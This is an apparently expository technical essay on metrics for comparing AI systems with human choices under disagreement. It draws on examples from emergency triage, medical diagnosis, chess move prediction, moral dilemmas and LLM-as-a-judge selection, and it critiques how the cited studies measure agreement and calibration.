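When the system and the physician each list k diagnoses, a dialogue has k² pairs that could match. Recall is a top-k match between the two lists, so any shared diagnosis counts, and it rises even faster with k than a match with a single choice. With ten possible diagnoses, two random lists of three would overlap in 71% of cases, whereas one random list of three would contain a given single choice in only 30%. Precision, the share of pairs that match, averages 1/K for random lists of any length, where K is the number of possible diagnoses. But two identical lists of three different diagnoses match in only three of nine pairs, so even perfect agreement gives a precision of 33%.

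For this reason, the researchers divide each score by the corresponding score between physicians. Let P(A, E) be the precision between the system and one physician, and P(E, E′) the precision between two physicians. The relative precision is then:

RPAD = [(1 − H) × max P(A, E) + H × mean P(A, E)] / [(1 − H) × min P(E, E′) + H × mean P(E, E′)]

Relative recall, RRAD, has the same formula with recall in place of precision. The evaluator chooses the "hardness" H between 0 and 1. At H = 1, the formula compares the system's average agreement with physicians to the physicians' average agreement with each other. At H = 0, it compares the system's highest agreement with any physician to the lowest agreement between two physicians, which is a much easier test. In both cases, a value above 1 favours the system.

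These are some of the results at H = 1:

| Model | Relative precision with one diagnosis | Relative recall with three |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Qwen-72B | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| Llama-405B | 0.88 | 0.92 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-405B tie when only one diagnosis counts, but DeepSeek-R1 is well ahead when three count. Its alternatives were evidently closer to the physicians' diagnoses, which would matter to a doctor looking for ideas. Top-k matching can reveal differences like this one, though it can also hide others.

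A model can score above 1 just by giving popular answers, so a value above 1 doesn't show that it diagnoses better than a physician. When each side gives one diagnosis, precision and recall both equal the rate of agreement. At the original emergency desk, the majority follower would therefore score 81/73, or 1.11, and even the constant policy would score 75/73, or 1.03. The study used the physicians' answers as its ground truth. In the first half of the dialogues, however, the expert playing the patient knew the scripted disease, and comparing the models' diagnoses with it might have shown whether higher agreement meant greater accuracy.

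Kopanichuk and colleagues prefer relative scores partly because physicians differ so much that, they write, absolute scores can vary severalfold depending on which expert is the reference. Their results suggest that this can't be true of every score. For recall with three diagnoses, Llama-405B failed even the easy test, so its best result with any physician was below the worst result between two physicians. Its average was 92% of the physicians' average, so every pair of physicians must have scored at least 92% of that average.

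The researchers also give three reasons for not using kappa. Standard kappa considers only the first diagnosis, it treats closely related diagnoses as complete disagreement, and extending it to the top k inflates agreement. The last objection is right, as the corrected scores for the patient with chest pain show, but it also applies to their own measure, recall. Dividing by the physicians' recall keeps the comparison fair only if everyone lists the same number of diagnoses.

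The objection about related diagnoses applies to any score that relies on exact labels. Kopanichuk and colleagues address it by training a program to classify whether two written diagnoses match. The program was right for 98% of 1,469 test pairs, but its precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.90 imply that only about one pair in ten was a true match. Always answering "no match" would therefore have been right about 90% of the time. The rules also count two diagnoses as a match if one is a more specific form of the other, so a system can raise its score by giving vague diagnoses, much as it can by listing more options. For example, "gastroenteritis" would match both one physician's "rotavirus gastroenteritis" and another's diagnosis of gastroenteritis from a different virus.

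### Predicting chess moves

Chess offers far more data on human choices than medicine. Researchers who want a program to play like a person usually measure move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the program's first choice is the move the human player made. This is a top-1 match with one person. Different players often choose different moves in the same position, so no program can reach 100%.

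*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of neural networks trained on chess games between players at different skill levels. The networks predicted human moves with 46% to just over 52% accuracy, depending on how close the test players were in skill to the players in the training games. Stockfish and Leela are much stronger engines, but their moves matched the human moves no more than 46% of the time at any skill level.

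*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) raised the accuracy to 57.1% with a new version, Maia-3. The test used 884,049 positions from online games, leaving out the first ten moves, which a program can easily memorize, and moves made once a player was short of time. On the same positions, the original Maia scored 51.6%, its successor Maia-2 52.0%, and a rival program, Allie, 55.9%.

A top-k match rate means little without the value of k. The chess predictor in *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) matched the human move in 21.3% of 5,976 positions with its first choice, 42.5% with its first three and 54.8% with its first five. A program that plays a game has to choose one move, and the predictor's first choices matched far less often than Maia-3's, although the 54.8% looks close to Maia-3's figure. Five suggestions could still help a coach who wants to know which moves a student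 is likely to consider.

Many chess programs also give each legal move a probability, which allows an evaluator to measure more than whether the human move came first. *Maia-2* (2024) compared the confidence of the first two Maia versions in the move that the person actually played. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, report the average of that probability as "expected accuracy", alongside ordinary move matching. On 127,852 positions from rapid games, the two measures pick different winners:

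| Program | Human move came first | Average probability of the human move |
|---|---|---|
| Allie | 56.0% | 43.5% |
| UniMaia-Aux | 54.9% | 44.3% |

Allie's first choice matches the human move more often, while UniMaia-Aux gives the human move a higher probability on average. Siu and Istead suggest that UniMaia-Aux has higher expected accuracy than the basic UniMaia on several tests because it is better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities are closer to how often people play each move. Expected accuracy can't show this, because it is the chance that a move drawn from a program's probabilities matches a random person's move, and that chance is highest for a program that always plays the most common human move. If Allie gave its first choice a probability of 100% in every position, its expected accuracy would rise from 43.5% to 56.0%, even though every other move people play would then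 have a probability of zero.

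## What does it take to match the whole distribution of human choices?

In chess, expected accuracy rewards false certainty. To avoid this, an evaluator needs a score that is best when the system's probabilities equal the distribution of human choices.

### Four measures of distance

Evaluators commonly use four measures of the distance between people's shares for a case, p(k), and the system's probabilities, q(k):

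- Total variation is ½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)|. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. With two options, it is the difference between the two probabilities of "admit".
- Squared distance, also called Brier distance, is Σ (p(k) − q(k))².
- Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) from people to the system is Σ p(k) ln(p(k) / q(k)), measured in units called nats.
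- Jensen-Shannon divergence compares p and q with their average, m. It is half the KL from p to m plus half the KL from q to m, and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) describes KL as expected excess surprise. KL measures how much more surprising people's choices are, on average, to someone who relies on the system's probabilities than to someone who knows the true shares. If the system gives zero probability to an option that some people choose, KL is infinite.

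The table shows the average distance for each policy at the emergency desk:

| Policy | Total variation | Squared distance | Jensen-Shannon | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like sampler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority follower | 0.19 | 0.110 | 0.074 | infinite |
| Rate matcher | 0.21 | 0.105 | 0.033 | 0.133 |
| Constant policy | 0.25 | 0.230 | 0.107 | infinite |

All four measures rank the human-like sampler first, which neither majority accuracy nor kappa did, but they differ on second place. The majority follower's probabilities are off by 10 points in the 70 easy cases and by 40 points in the other 30, while the rate matcher's are off by 15 and 35. Total variation adds up these errors and puts the majority follower slightly ahead. Squaring the errors gives more weight to the 40-point ones, which is enough to reverse the order, and the other two measures penalize false certainty even more.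 Three of the four measures therefore rank the rate matcher, which ignores all information about the patient, above the majority follower, which makes the most common human choice in every case.

An evaluator can avoid infinite KL by giving every option a small minimum probability, but the result depends heavily on the minimum chosen. The majority follower's KL rises from 0.45 with a minimum of 1% to 0.88 with a minimum of 0.1%, although the policy hardly changes and its total variation rises only from 0.18 to 0.19.

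The direction of KL also matters. The majority follower's divergence from the system to people is a finite 0.227, because this version ignores options that the system never picks. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, prefer the direction from people to the system for this reason. When people split 60/30/10, a system that matches the split scores 0 in the system-to-people direction and one that always picks the first option scores 0.51, so the paper is wrong to claim that the second system scores lowest. The system-to-people direction favours a single option only when the system can't reproduce the full split.

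### Scoring probabilities against one person's answer

An evaluator with only one recorded decision per patient can still reward accurate probabilities by using a proper scoring rule, under which a system gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

The Brier score is one such rule. It treats the recorded answer as a distribution with 100% on that answer and takes the squared distance from q. Averaged over the people who might have made the decision, it comes to

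expected Brier score = Σ (p(k) − q(k))² + (1 − Σ p(k)²)

The second term measures how much people disagree, and no system can change it. At the desk it averages 0.27, so the human-like sampler scores 0.27, the rate matcher 0.375, the majority follower 0.38 and the constant policy 0.50. Squared distance from the full distribution ranks them in the same order. Similarly, the average logarithmic score, −ln q(h) for a recorded answer h, ranks systems by KL divergence. With enough cases, a hospital can rank systems by how well they match p without knowing p for any patient. But it can't tell how close the best system is to a perfect match, because it doesn't know the average disagreement, which is 0.27 here.

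Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence lose this property when there is only one answer per case. For the patient whom 70% would admit, a system gets the best expected score by reporting the following probability of "admit":

| Measure applied to one person's answer | Best probability to report |
|---|---|
| Squared distance (Brier score) | 70% |
| KL (logarithmic score) | 70% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | about 82% |
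| Total variation | 100% |

Total variation from a single answer is 1 − q(h), so in chess, minimizing it is the same as maximizing expected accuracy. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, call total variation a proper scoring rule. That holds in their work, where the full distribution is available, but not for single answers.

### Why calibration against majority labels fails

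Developers often check a system's probabilities by measuring calibration. They group cases by the system's confidence in its top answer, then compare each group's average confidence with the share of its top answers that were correct. The average gap across groups is the expected calibration error. If the system is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 90 are correct, the gap is zero.

This works for questions with known answers, but goes wrong when people disagree and "correct" means "equal to the majority label". Suppose a system reports the exact human shares at the desk. Its top answer is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%. But its confidence is 90% in the 70 easy cases and 60% in the other 30, which gives it a calibration error of 0.19. The majority follower, which is 100% confident in every answer, has a calibration error of zero.

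Baan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on ChaosNLI, which contains sentence pairs from SNLI, MNLI and a third dataset on which the original labellers had disagreed. A hundred people labelled each pair. On the SNLI part, a classifier that reproduced the human shares exactly had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task. Temperature scaling, which softens all of a model's probabilities by the same factor, cut RoBERTa's calibration error to 0.03 but reduced its average total variation distance from the human shares only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling reduced both the number of very bad mismatches and the number of pairs on which RoBERTa matched people almost perfectly.

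Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found the same conflict when comparing two ways of training a model. Training on majority labels gave a lower calibration error (0.036 against 0.098), but training on the full human distributions matched people more closely, with a much lower KL (0.136 against 0.226).

One remedy is to measure calibration against a randomly drawn person's answer instead of the majority label. The human-like sampler is then perfectly calibrated, but the rate matcher is too, because it gives every patient a 25% chance of admission and people admit 25% of all patients.

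### Matching the total and matching each case

The rate matcher also scores perfectly if an evaluator compares only overall admission rates, even though it sends home three quarters of the patients most people would admit.

A formula that Kohli adapts from weather forecasting separates these two kinds of success. First, group the cases to which the system gave the same probabilities. Then

squared distance = calibration error − resolution + spread

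The calibration error here is the squared gap between the system's probabilities and the average human shares in each group. Resolution is how much the human shares differ between groups, so it measures how well the system sorts the cases. Spread is how much the human shares vary over all cases, so it is the same for every system.

| Policy | Calibration error | Resolution | Spread | Squared distance |
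|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like sampler | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0 |
| Rate matcher | 0 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Majority follower | 0.110 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.110 |
| Constant policy | 0.125 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.230 |

The rate matcher and the majority follower have nearly the same squared distance for opposite reasons. The majority follower sorts the patients as well as possible, but its answers are far too certain. The rate matcher's probabilities are right on average but don't distinguish one patient from another. Replacing the majority follower's two answers with probabilities of 10% and 60% would fix it, whereas fixing the rate matcher would require learning how to tell the patients apart.

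In Kohli's experiment, switching from majority labels to full distributions reduced calibration error from 0.033 to 0.005 and raised resolution from 0.160 to 0.171. Better calibration therefore accounted for about 70% of the gain in squared distance, and better resolution accounted for the rest.

Studies that simulate populations often report how closely the simulated answers match human answers in aggregate. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on predicting people's moves in economic games, their answers to personality questions and some of their traits. For most of these tasks, the researchers scored each prediction against that person's actual answer, then compared the pooled predictions with the pooled human answers using the Wasserstein distance. This measure takes the order of the options into account, so predicting 9 instead of 10 counts as a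 smaller error than predicting 2, whereas total variation counts both errors equally.

Models that predicted individuals well didn't always match the pooled distribution well. General-purpose models predicted the average well but understated how much people vary, while models trained specifically on behavioural data preserved more of that variation but were often worse at predicting individuals. This is roughly the difference between the majority follower and the rate matcher. A model that ignored all information about a person and drew its answers from the population's would do very well on the pooled comparison.

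### How many people have to decide each case?

With only a few people per case, the observed shares differ from the true ones by chance, and even a perfect system appears to miss. The table shows the average total variation at the desk if the evaluator compares each policy with a small sample of physicians:

| Physicians per case | Human-like sampler | Majority follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
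| 2 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

With one or two physicians per case, total variation ranks the two policies in the wrong order. Squared distance and KL don't have this problem on average, because sampling adds the same amount to every system's score. For squared distance with n people per case, that amount is (1 − Σ p(k)²) / n, which is 0.27 / n at the desk.

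An evaluator can judge a system's score by comparing it with the score a second group of people would get against the first. Two groups of five physicians at the desk would have an average squared distance of 0.108. A system with the exact human probabilities would score 0.054 against either group, because only the group's choices contain sampling noise. Beating a second group is therefore weak evidence that a system matches the human distribution. With groups of two, even the majority follower beats a second group, scoring 0.245 to the group's 0.27.

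Baan and colleagues used a version of this comparison for ChaosNLI. They drew 20 of the 100 votes on each sentence pair and measured how far those 20 were from all 100, then repeated this with a second draw. The two draws gave almost the same spread of errors, and RoBERTa's errors were often much larger. (The comparison flatters people slightly, since the 20 votes are also among the 100.)

How many annotators are enough also depends on the score. Kohli trained models on labels from between 3 and 100 annotators per sentence pair and always tested them against all 100. One score was KL. The other was entropy correlation, which is high if the model is most unsure on the items where people disagree most. (The entropy of a distribution, −Σ p(k) ln p(k), is larger the more evenly the choices are spread.) The table shows how much of the total gain from using 100 annotators instead of majority labels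 each smaller number achieved:

| Annotators per item in training | Gain in KL | Gain in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Kohli's explanation is that KL depends mostly on the share of the most popular option, which a few people are enough to estimate. Entropy also depends on the less popular options, which a small sample often misses entirely. In a smaller test with conversations that people rated as safe or unsafe, three annotators similarly produced 90% of the gain in KL but only 62% of the gain in entropy correlation.

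These percentages apply to training data, so they don't show that ten people per case are enough to test a system. Kohli also found that the entropy of three people's labels correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, rising to 0.74 with ten people and 0.85 with twenty. Someone testing a system with three labels per item therefore has only a rough idea of which items are contested.

Asking each person for more information is one way to save money. Pavlovic and colleagues showed people images of handwritten digits and asked them to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, instead of naming one. About six people per image were enough for models trained on their answers to outperform models trained on majority labels. Replacing people with software was less successful. One set of artificially blended digits already had computer-generated probabilities, but the most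 likely label changed for about a third of the images when people labelled them.

### Three ways to get probabilities from a language model

An evaluator can estimate a language model's distribution of answers by asking it to state percentages, by reading its token probabilities (the chances it assigns to "A", "B" and so on as the next piece of text), or by asking it the same question many times and counting the answers. These methods can give very different results.

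Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared stated percentages and token probabilities with a variant of the third method, in which the model writes 30 sampled answers in a row. The models had to predict how groups such as Democrats or women had answered survey questions, or how likely they were to read certain books. For GPT-4, the average total variation was:

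| Method | Total variation from people |
|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 |
| 30 answers in a row | 0.278 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 |
| Equal probability for every option, without a model | 0.363 |

GPT-4's token probabilities were further from the distribution of people's answers than a uniform guess was. They were too concentrated on one answer, and softening them reduced the distance to 0.273. The sequence of 30 answers is limited by its small sample size, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. In a simpler test, the researchers told models the bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities didn't match the stated bias, although the models could write down the right percentages or produce a suitable sequence of heads and tails.

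Meister and colleagues conclude that earlier work based on token probabilities underestimated how well models match people, and *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated percentages for this reason. But stated percentages show how well a model can describe people's choices, while token probabilities show how likely it is to give each answer itself. If a hospital asked GPT-4 for one decision per patient, the decisions would follow the token probabilities. To behave like the human-like sampler, the hospital's software would have to ask for percentages and then use them to draw each decision at random.

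*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the token probabilities of language-model judges were always more concentrated when the judge wrote an explanation first. When GPT-4o chose between two answers on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of its verdict fell from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The explanation has already determined the verdict by the time the model gives it. Any remaining uncertainty is about which explanation the model would write, and an evaluator can observe that only by running the whole process repeatedly.

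### Who gets the kidney?

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared models with people on a moral choice. Each of 14 scenarios described two patients by age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and the decider had to give one of them the only available kidney. The researchers presented each scenario 60 times to each of eight models from 2024 and 2025.

People gave the less common answer 17.31% of the time. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.24% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). These percentages seem to count how often each decider departed from its own usual answer, because some models' usual answers differed from people's. Unlike most people, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer dependents when nothing else differed.

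The models therefore varied too little and sometimes settled on the less popular choice. Total variation would count both faults. A model that always gave people's majority answer would avoid the second fault, but its average total variation from people's choices would still be 0.17. In another set of scenarios, the models agreed with people when one patient was better off on every attribute, but often chose the minority option when the attributes conflicted.

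Some people would rather not choose. When a coin flip was an option, people chose it far more often than any model did. Rewording that option, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney", made little difference for most models.

The researchers then trained four smaller open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on ten further decisions by each person. Training raised the share of choices that the best model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted correctly from 58% to 77%, or from 45% to 66% when a coin flip was possible. Before training, none of the four models chose the coin flip, and afterwards they chose it often. But over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a firm choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

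Dickerson and colleagues take this to mean that the models haven't learned when indecision is appropriate. The figures don't establish that, because each comes from a comparison with one person's answer. Suppose that in every case, a quarter of people would flip a coin. If a model sampled its answers with exactly the same probabilities as people, 75% of its coin flips would still coincide with a person's firm choice, and it would miss 75% of people's coin flips. To find out whether the models were indecisive in the wrong cases, the researchers would need several people's answers to each case, or a proper scoring rule applied to the models' probabilities.

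### Everyday dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses more answers per case. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. It has 51,776 judgments of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", about 32 per dilemma. Because models are trained on a lot of Reddit text, the researchers reworded the posts and kept only those that GPT-4o-mini no longer identified as coming from the forum.

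Researchers put each dilemma to a model as many times as people had judged it, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with the human share. With two options, the gap between these shares is the total variation distance. The average gap was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.22 for a panel that drew its answers from all the models tested. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the gaps rose to about 0.34 and 0.30, and the models often gave the same answer, usually "acceptable", in nearly every trial.

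Chance explains only a small part of those gaps. Two groups of 32 people would differ by about 0.10 on an evenly divided dilemma and by less on a clear one. The dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas in five bands of agreement, from 50–60% to 90–100%, so a system that always gave the majority answer would be off by about 0.45 in the most divided band, 0.05 in the clearest, and 0.25 on average. A system that reported 50% for every dilemma would be off by about 0.05 in the most divided band and 0.45 in the clearest, and would also average 0.25. Overall, the GPT models did no better than either of these simple policies, and the panel did only slightly better.

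Part of the pattern by level of agreement is arithmetic, because any system that gives firm answers will be further from people when people are divided. Even so, a gap of 0.30 on the most divided dilemmas is a real failure, since an uninformed guess of 50% would have been off by only 0.05.

A language model's "temperature" setting also affects the match. It controls how random the model's answers are, and at 0 the model nearly always gives its most likely answer. GPT-4o-mini's average gap was 0.34 at a temperature of 0 and 0.25 at a temperature of 1, so a developer could narrow the gap without teaching the model anything about people.

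Russo and colleagues reduced the gap further by telling the model which values to consider each time it answered. They drew these values at random, according to how often people had mentioned them when explaining their judgments of similar dilemmas. The average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and on the most divided dilemmas it fell from 0.31 to 0.05. The 0.05 gap is smaller than the expected difference between two groups of people. However, the researchers estimated how common each value was from the same dataset they used to test the method, so a test on new dilemmas would be more convincing.

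### Nine models in place of nine people

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether combining different models reproduces the variety in human answers. The test used nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a temperature of 0, each model gave one answer for each of 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, and Kohli compared the nine votes with those of 100 people.

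| Human disagreement | Total variation between panel and people |
|---|---|
| Lowest third | 0.192 |
| Middle third | 0.261 |
| Highest third | 0.345 |
| All pairs | 0.266 |

Nine votes can't match 100 exactly. Kohli gives no figure for how close nine people would come, but it can be estimated. If people split 90/7/3 over the three labels, nine people drawn at random would be about 0.10 away from the true shares. The distance would be about 0.17 for a 62/25/13 split and about 0.18 for an even split. The panel's distance on the most contested pairs was therefore roughly twice what nine people would produce.

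The main reason is that the models tend to depart from the human majority on the same pairs. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation), where k is the number of judges. Nine judges with this correlation are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Human votes are also correlated, because some pairs are hard for everyone, but ten human votes per pair were worth about 5.8 independent ones. At the models' level of correlation, even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth fewer than 2.6.

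## Do the statistics pick different systems?

The four policies at the emergency desk finish in a different order on almost every statistic:

| Statistic | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy | Majority follower | Human-like sampler | Constant policy | Rate matcher |
| Agreement with a random person | Majority follower | Constant policy | Human-like sampler | Rate matcher |
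| Cohen's kappa | Majority follower | Human-like sampler | Constant policy and rate matcher tie | |
| Total variation | Human-like sampler | Majority follower | Rate matcher | Constant policy |
| Squared distance | Human-like sampler | Rate matcher | Majority follower | Constant policy |

These policies are deliberately extreme, so the table doesn't show how often real systems would change rank. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied that question for language models that judge other models' output, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They compared nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks for properties such as toxicity, factual accuracy and relevance. In the worst case, the judge chosen the usual way performed 31% worse than the judge chosen by their method.

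They trace much of the problem to the way evaluators question people, before anyone calculates a statistic.

### What a forced choice hides

Most rating tasks ask people to pick exactly one option. Someone who finds two options reasonable has to drop one, and the data don't record that they did. Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters for every option they would accept, which they call the rater's "response set".

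Suppose that for one patient at the emergency desk, 30% of physicians would accept only admission, 10% would accept only sending the patient home, and 60% would accept either. If the physicians in the last group always admit when they have to choose, 90% of all physicians admit. Two programs assess the same patient:

| | Accepts only "admit" | Accepts only "send home" | Accepts either | Admits when forced to choose |
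|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 30% | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| Program A | 30% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Program B | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Program A has exactly the physicians' views about what is acceptable, but when in doubt it sends the patient home, so it is wrong by majority accuracy. Program B matches the physicians' forced choices perfectly, so it gets the best possible score even on KL divergence. Yet Program B accepts sending this patient home only 10% of the time, while 70% of physicians would accept doing so. If a hospital were short of beds and wanted to send patients home whenever at least half of its physicians found that acceptable, it would do better with Program A.

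In symbols, let θ(S) be the share of raters whose response set is S, and F(k | S) the chance that such a rater picks option k when forced to choose. The share of forced choices for option k is then

p(k) = Σ F(k | S) θ(S)

with the sum running over all response sets. The share of raters who would accept option k is the sum of θ(S) over only those sets that contain k. These acceptance shares can add up to more than 100%. For the patient above they are 90% for admission and 70% for sending home.

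Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if nobody would accept more than one option. Asking more people doesn't help, because different combinations of θ and F produce the same p. Adding an option such as "either would be reasonable" can help, since it gives undecided raters a separate answer.

An evaluator also has to decide how to combine the ratings. The framework distinguishes four methods, shown here for the same patient:

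| What the evaluator keeps | Result for the patient | Typical statistic |
|---|---|---|
| The most popular forced choice ("hard") | Admit | Majority accuracy |
| The shares of forced choices ("soft") | 90% admit, 10% home | KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence |
| Every option that enough raters accept, here at least half | Admit and home | Coverage: is the system's answer on this list? |
| The acceptance shares | 90% admit, 70% home | Squared error |

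### When can two statistics reverse a ranking?

Guerdan and colleagues state a general theorem that two measures can rank systems in opposite orders unless one is a monotone transformation of the other, meaning that whenever one score rises, the other does too. The proof uses a single case where one system scores higher on the first measure and another scores higher on the second. On a test made up entirely of that case, the two measures rank the systems in opposite orders.

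For example, suppose people split 60/30/10 over three options:

| | Probabilities | Top option matches the majority | KL from people to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 80/10/10 | Yes | 0.16 |
| Judge 2 | 40/50/10 | No | 0.09 |

Majority accuracy prefers Judge 1, while KL prefers Judge 2 because its probabilities are closer to people's overall. (This corrects an example in the paper, which gives the second judge 50/40/10. That judge's top option is also the majority's, so majority accuracy would rate the two judges equally.)

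The theorem as stated is slightly too strong. The expected Brier score isn't a monotone transformation of squared distance, because it includes a term for human disagreement, yet the two always rank systems in the same order. The proof works only if any two measures being compared disagree about systems facing the same human choice distribution.

A monotone relationship between two measures doesn't guarantee the same ranking either. With two options, squared distance is twice the square of total variation, so both measures rank systems in the same order on any single patient. But averaged over the desk's 100 cases, they rank the majority follower and the rate matcher in opposite orders. Two averages always give the same ranking if, on every case, one score equals a fixed positive multiple of the other plus a term that doesn't depend on the system.

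### How much do reversals matter?

A reversal between two nearly equal judges would do little harm, so Guerdan and colleagues measured how well the judge selected by each statistic did at two practical tasks. The first was to block items if the share of people who would accept the label "toxic" reached a cutoff, and to allow the rest. The second was to estimate how many items reached that cutoff.

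They first simulated 50 judges on 100 items. Each judge started with people's views about which options were acceptable, plus a random amount of noise. When people and judges leaned the same way in doubtful cases, or nobody accepted more than one option, all the statistics picked about equally good judges. When people leaned towards "toxic" in doubtful cases and judges leaned away, or the reverse, majority accuracy and chance-corrected agreement picked worse judges. In one simulation, four judges tied for the top score on one of these two measures, although they were not equally good at the practical task.

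In an earlier version of the paper, moving from one rating per item to three improved the selected judge more than switching to a better statistic did. With one rating per item, the decision to allow or block differed from the whole population's decision on 30% of items. Careless ratings did less damage than expected, even when 30% of them were wrong. That result may be too optimistic, because the simulated judges' noise was unrelated to people's mistakes. Errors in the human data could favour a judge that tends to make the same mistakes as the raters.

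The simulation also favors response sets by design, since acceptance shares determine both how the judges behave and which decisions count as correct. Suppose 55% of people think a comment could reasonably be called toxic, but only 30% would call it toxic if they had to choose. Under the study's rule with a cutoff of one half, a platform should block the comment. If the platform should instead follow what most people would choose, it should leave the comment up, and forced choices are the right data.

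A related weakness is that the human data for the 11 real tasks consisted only of forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often a person who gave one answer would also have accepted another. The maximum gap of 31% therefore depends partly on those assumptions. The judges' response sets were easier to obtain, because the researchers could ask the models both for a single answer and for every answer they would accept. How the models chose a single answer when more than one seemed acceptable varied by model and by task. In an example from the documentation for the study's software, the best judge, o3-mini, ranked fourth when the evaluator used forced choices.

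### Choosing a judge of toxic comments

The earlier version of the paper includes a case study that shows what the assumptions can do. It compared five language models as judges of comments from Civil Comments, a large public dataset. The available human answers were "very toxic", "toxic" and a merged category for "not toxic" and "hard to say". The researchers varied one unknown, β, the chance that someone in the merged category would also have accepted "toxic". If a share p of people called a comment toxic, the share who would accept that label is

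p + β(1 − p)

When β is 0.4, a comment that 20% of people called toxic reaches 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.52, which is just above the platform's cutoff of 0.5, so the platform blocks it.

The table shows which judge each statistic selected, and how often that judge's decision to allow or block matched people's:

| Statistic | β = 0 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 61% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 68% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 55% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 42% |
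| KL from judge to people | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 61% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 68% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 55% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 42% |
| KL from people to judge | Mistral Small, 6% | Mistral Small, 52% | Mistral Small, 84% | Mistral Small, 100% |
| Squared error on acceptance shares | Mistral Small, 6% | Mistral Small, 52% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 79% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 96% |
| Coverage | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 61% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 68% | GPT-4o mini, 64% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 96% |
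| Best judge available | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 61% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 68% | Mistral Small, 84% | Mistral Small, 100% |

No statistic selects the best judge in every column. When β is zero, KL divergence from people to judge selects a judge that makes the wrong decision on 94% of comments. Squared error on acceptance shares, the kind of measure Guerdan and colleagues recommend, selects the same judge. Majority accuracy does well when β is zero but badly when β is 0.4.

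Raising β can only move people's decisions from "allow" to "block". If Mistral Small's own decisions didn't depend on β, its agreement with people can rise from 6% to 100% only if it blocked at least 94% of the comments and people allowed at least 94% of them when β was zero. In that case, a filter that allowed everything would have matched people's decisions at least 94% of the time at β = 0, compared with 61% for the "best" judge. At the other end of the range, a filter that blocked everything would have done about as well as Mistral Small. The case study therefore mostly shows which judges are strict and which are lenient, and gives little evidence of whether any of them can tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

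### Why the two directions of KL disagree

A single comment is enough to show how the two versions of KL can select different judges. Suppose 20% of people call it toxic:

| | Probability of "toxic" | Decision at a 50% cutoff | KL from people to judge | KL from judge to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | Allow | | |
| Lenient judge | 1% | Allow | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Strict judge | 60% | Block | 0.33 | 0.38 |

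KL from people to judge heavily penalizes the lenient judge for giving almost no probability to an answer that a fifth of people gave, so the strict judge scores better even though it makes the wrong decision. KL from judge to people penalizes such omissions less. Something similar may explain the choice of Mistral Small, though the published table doesn't include the judges' probabilities.

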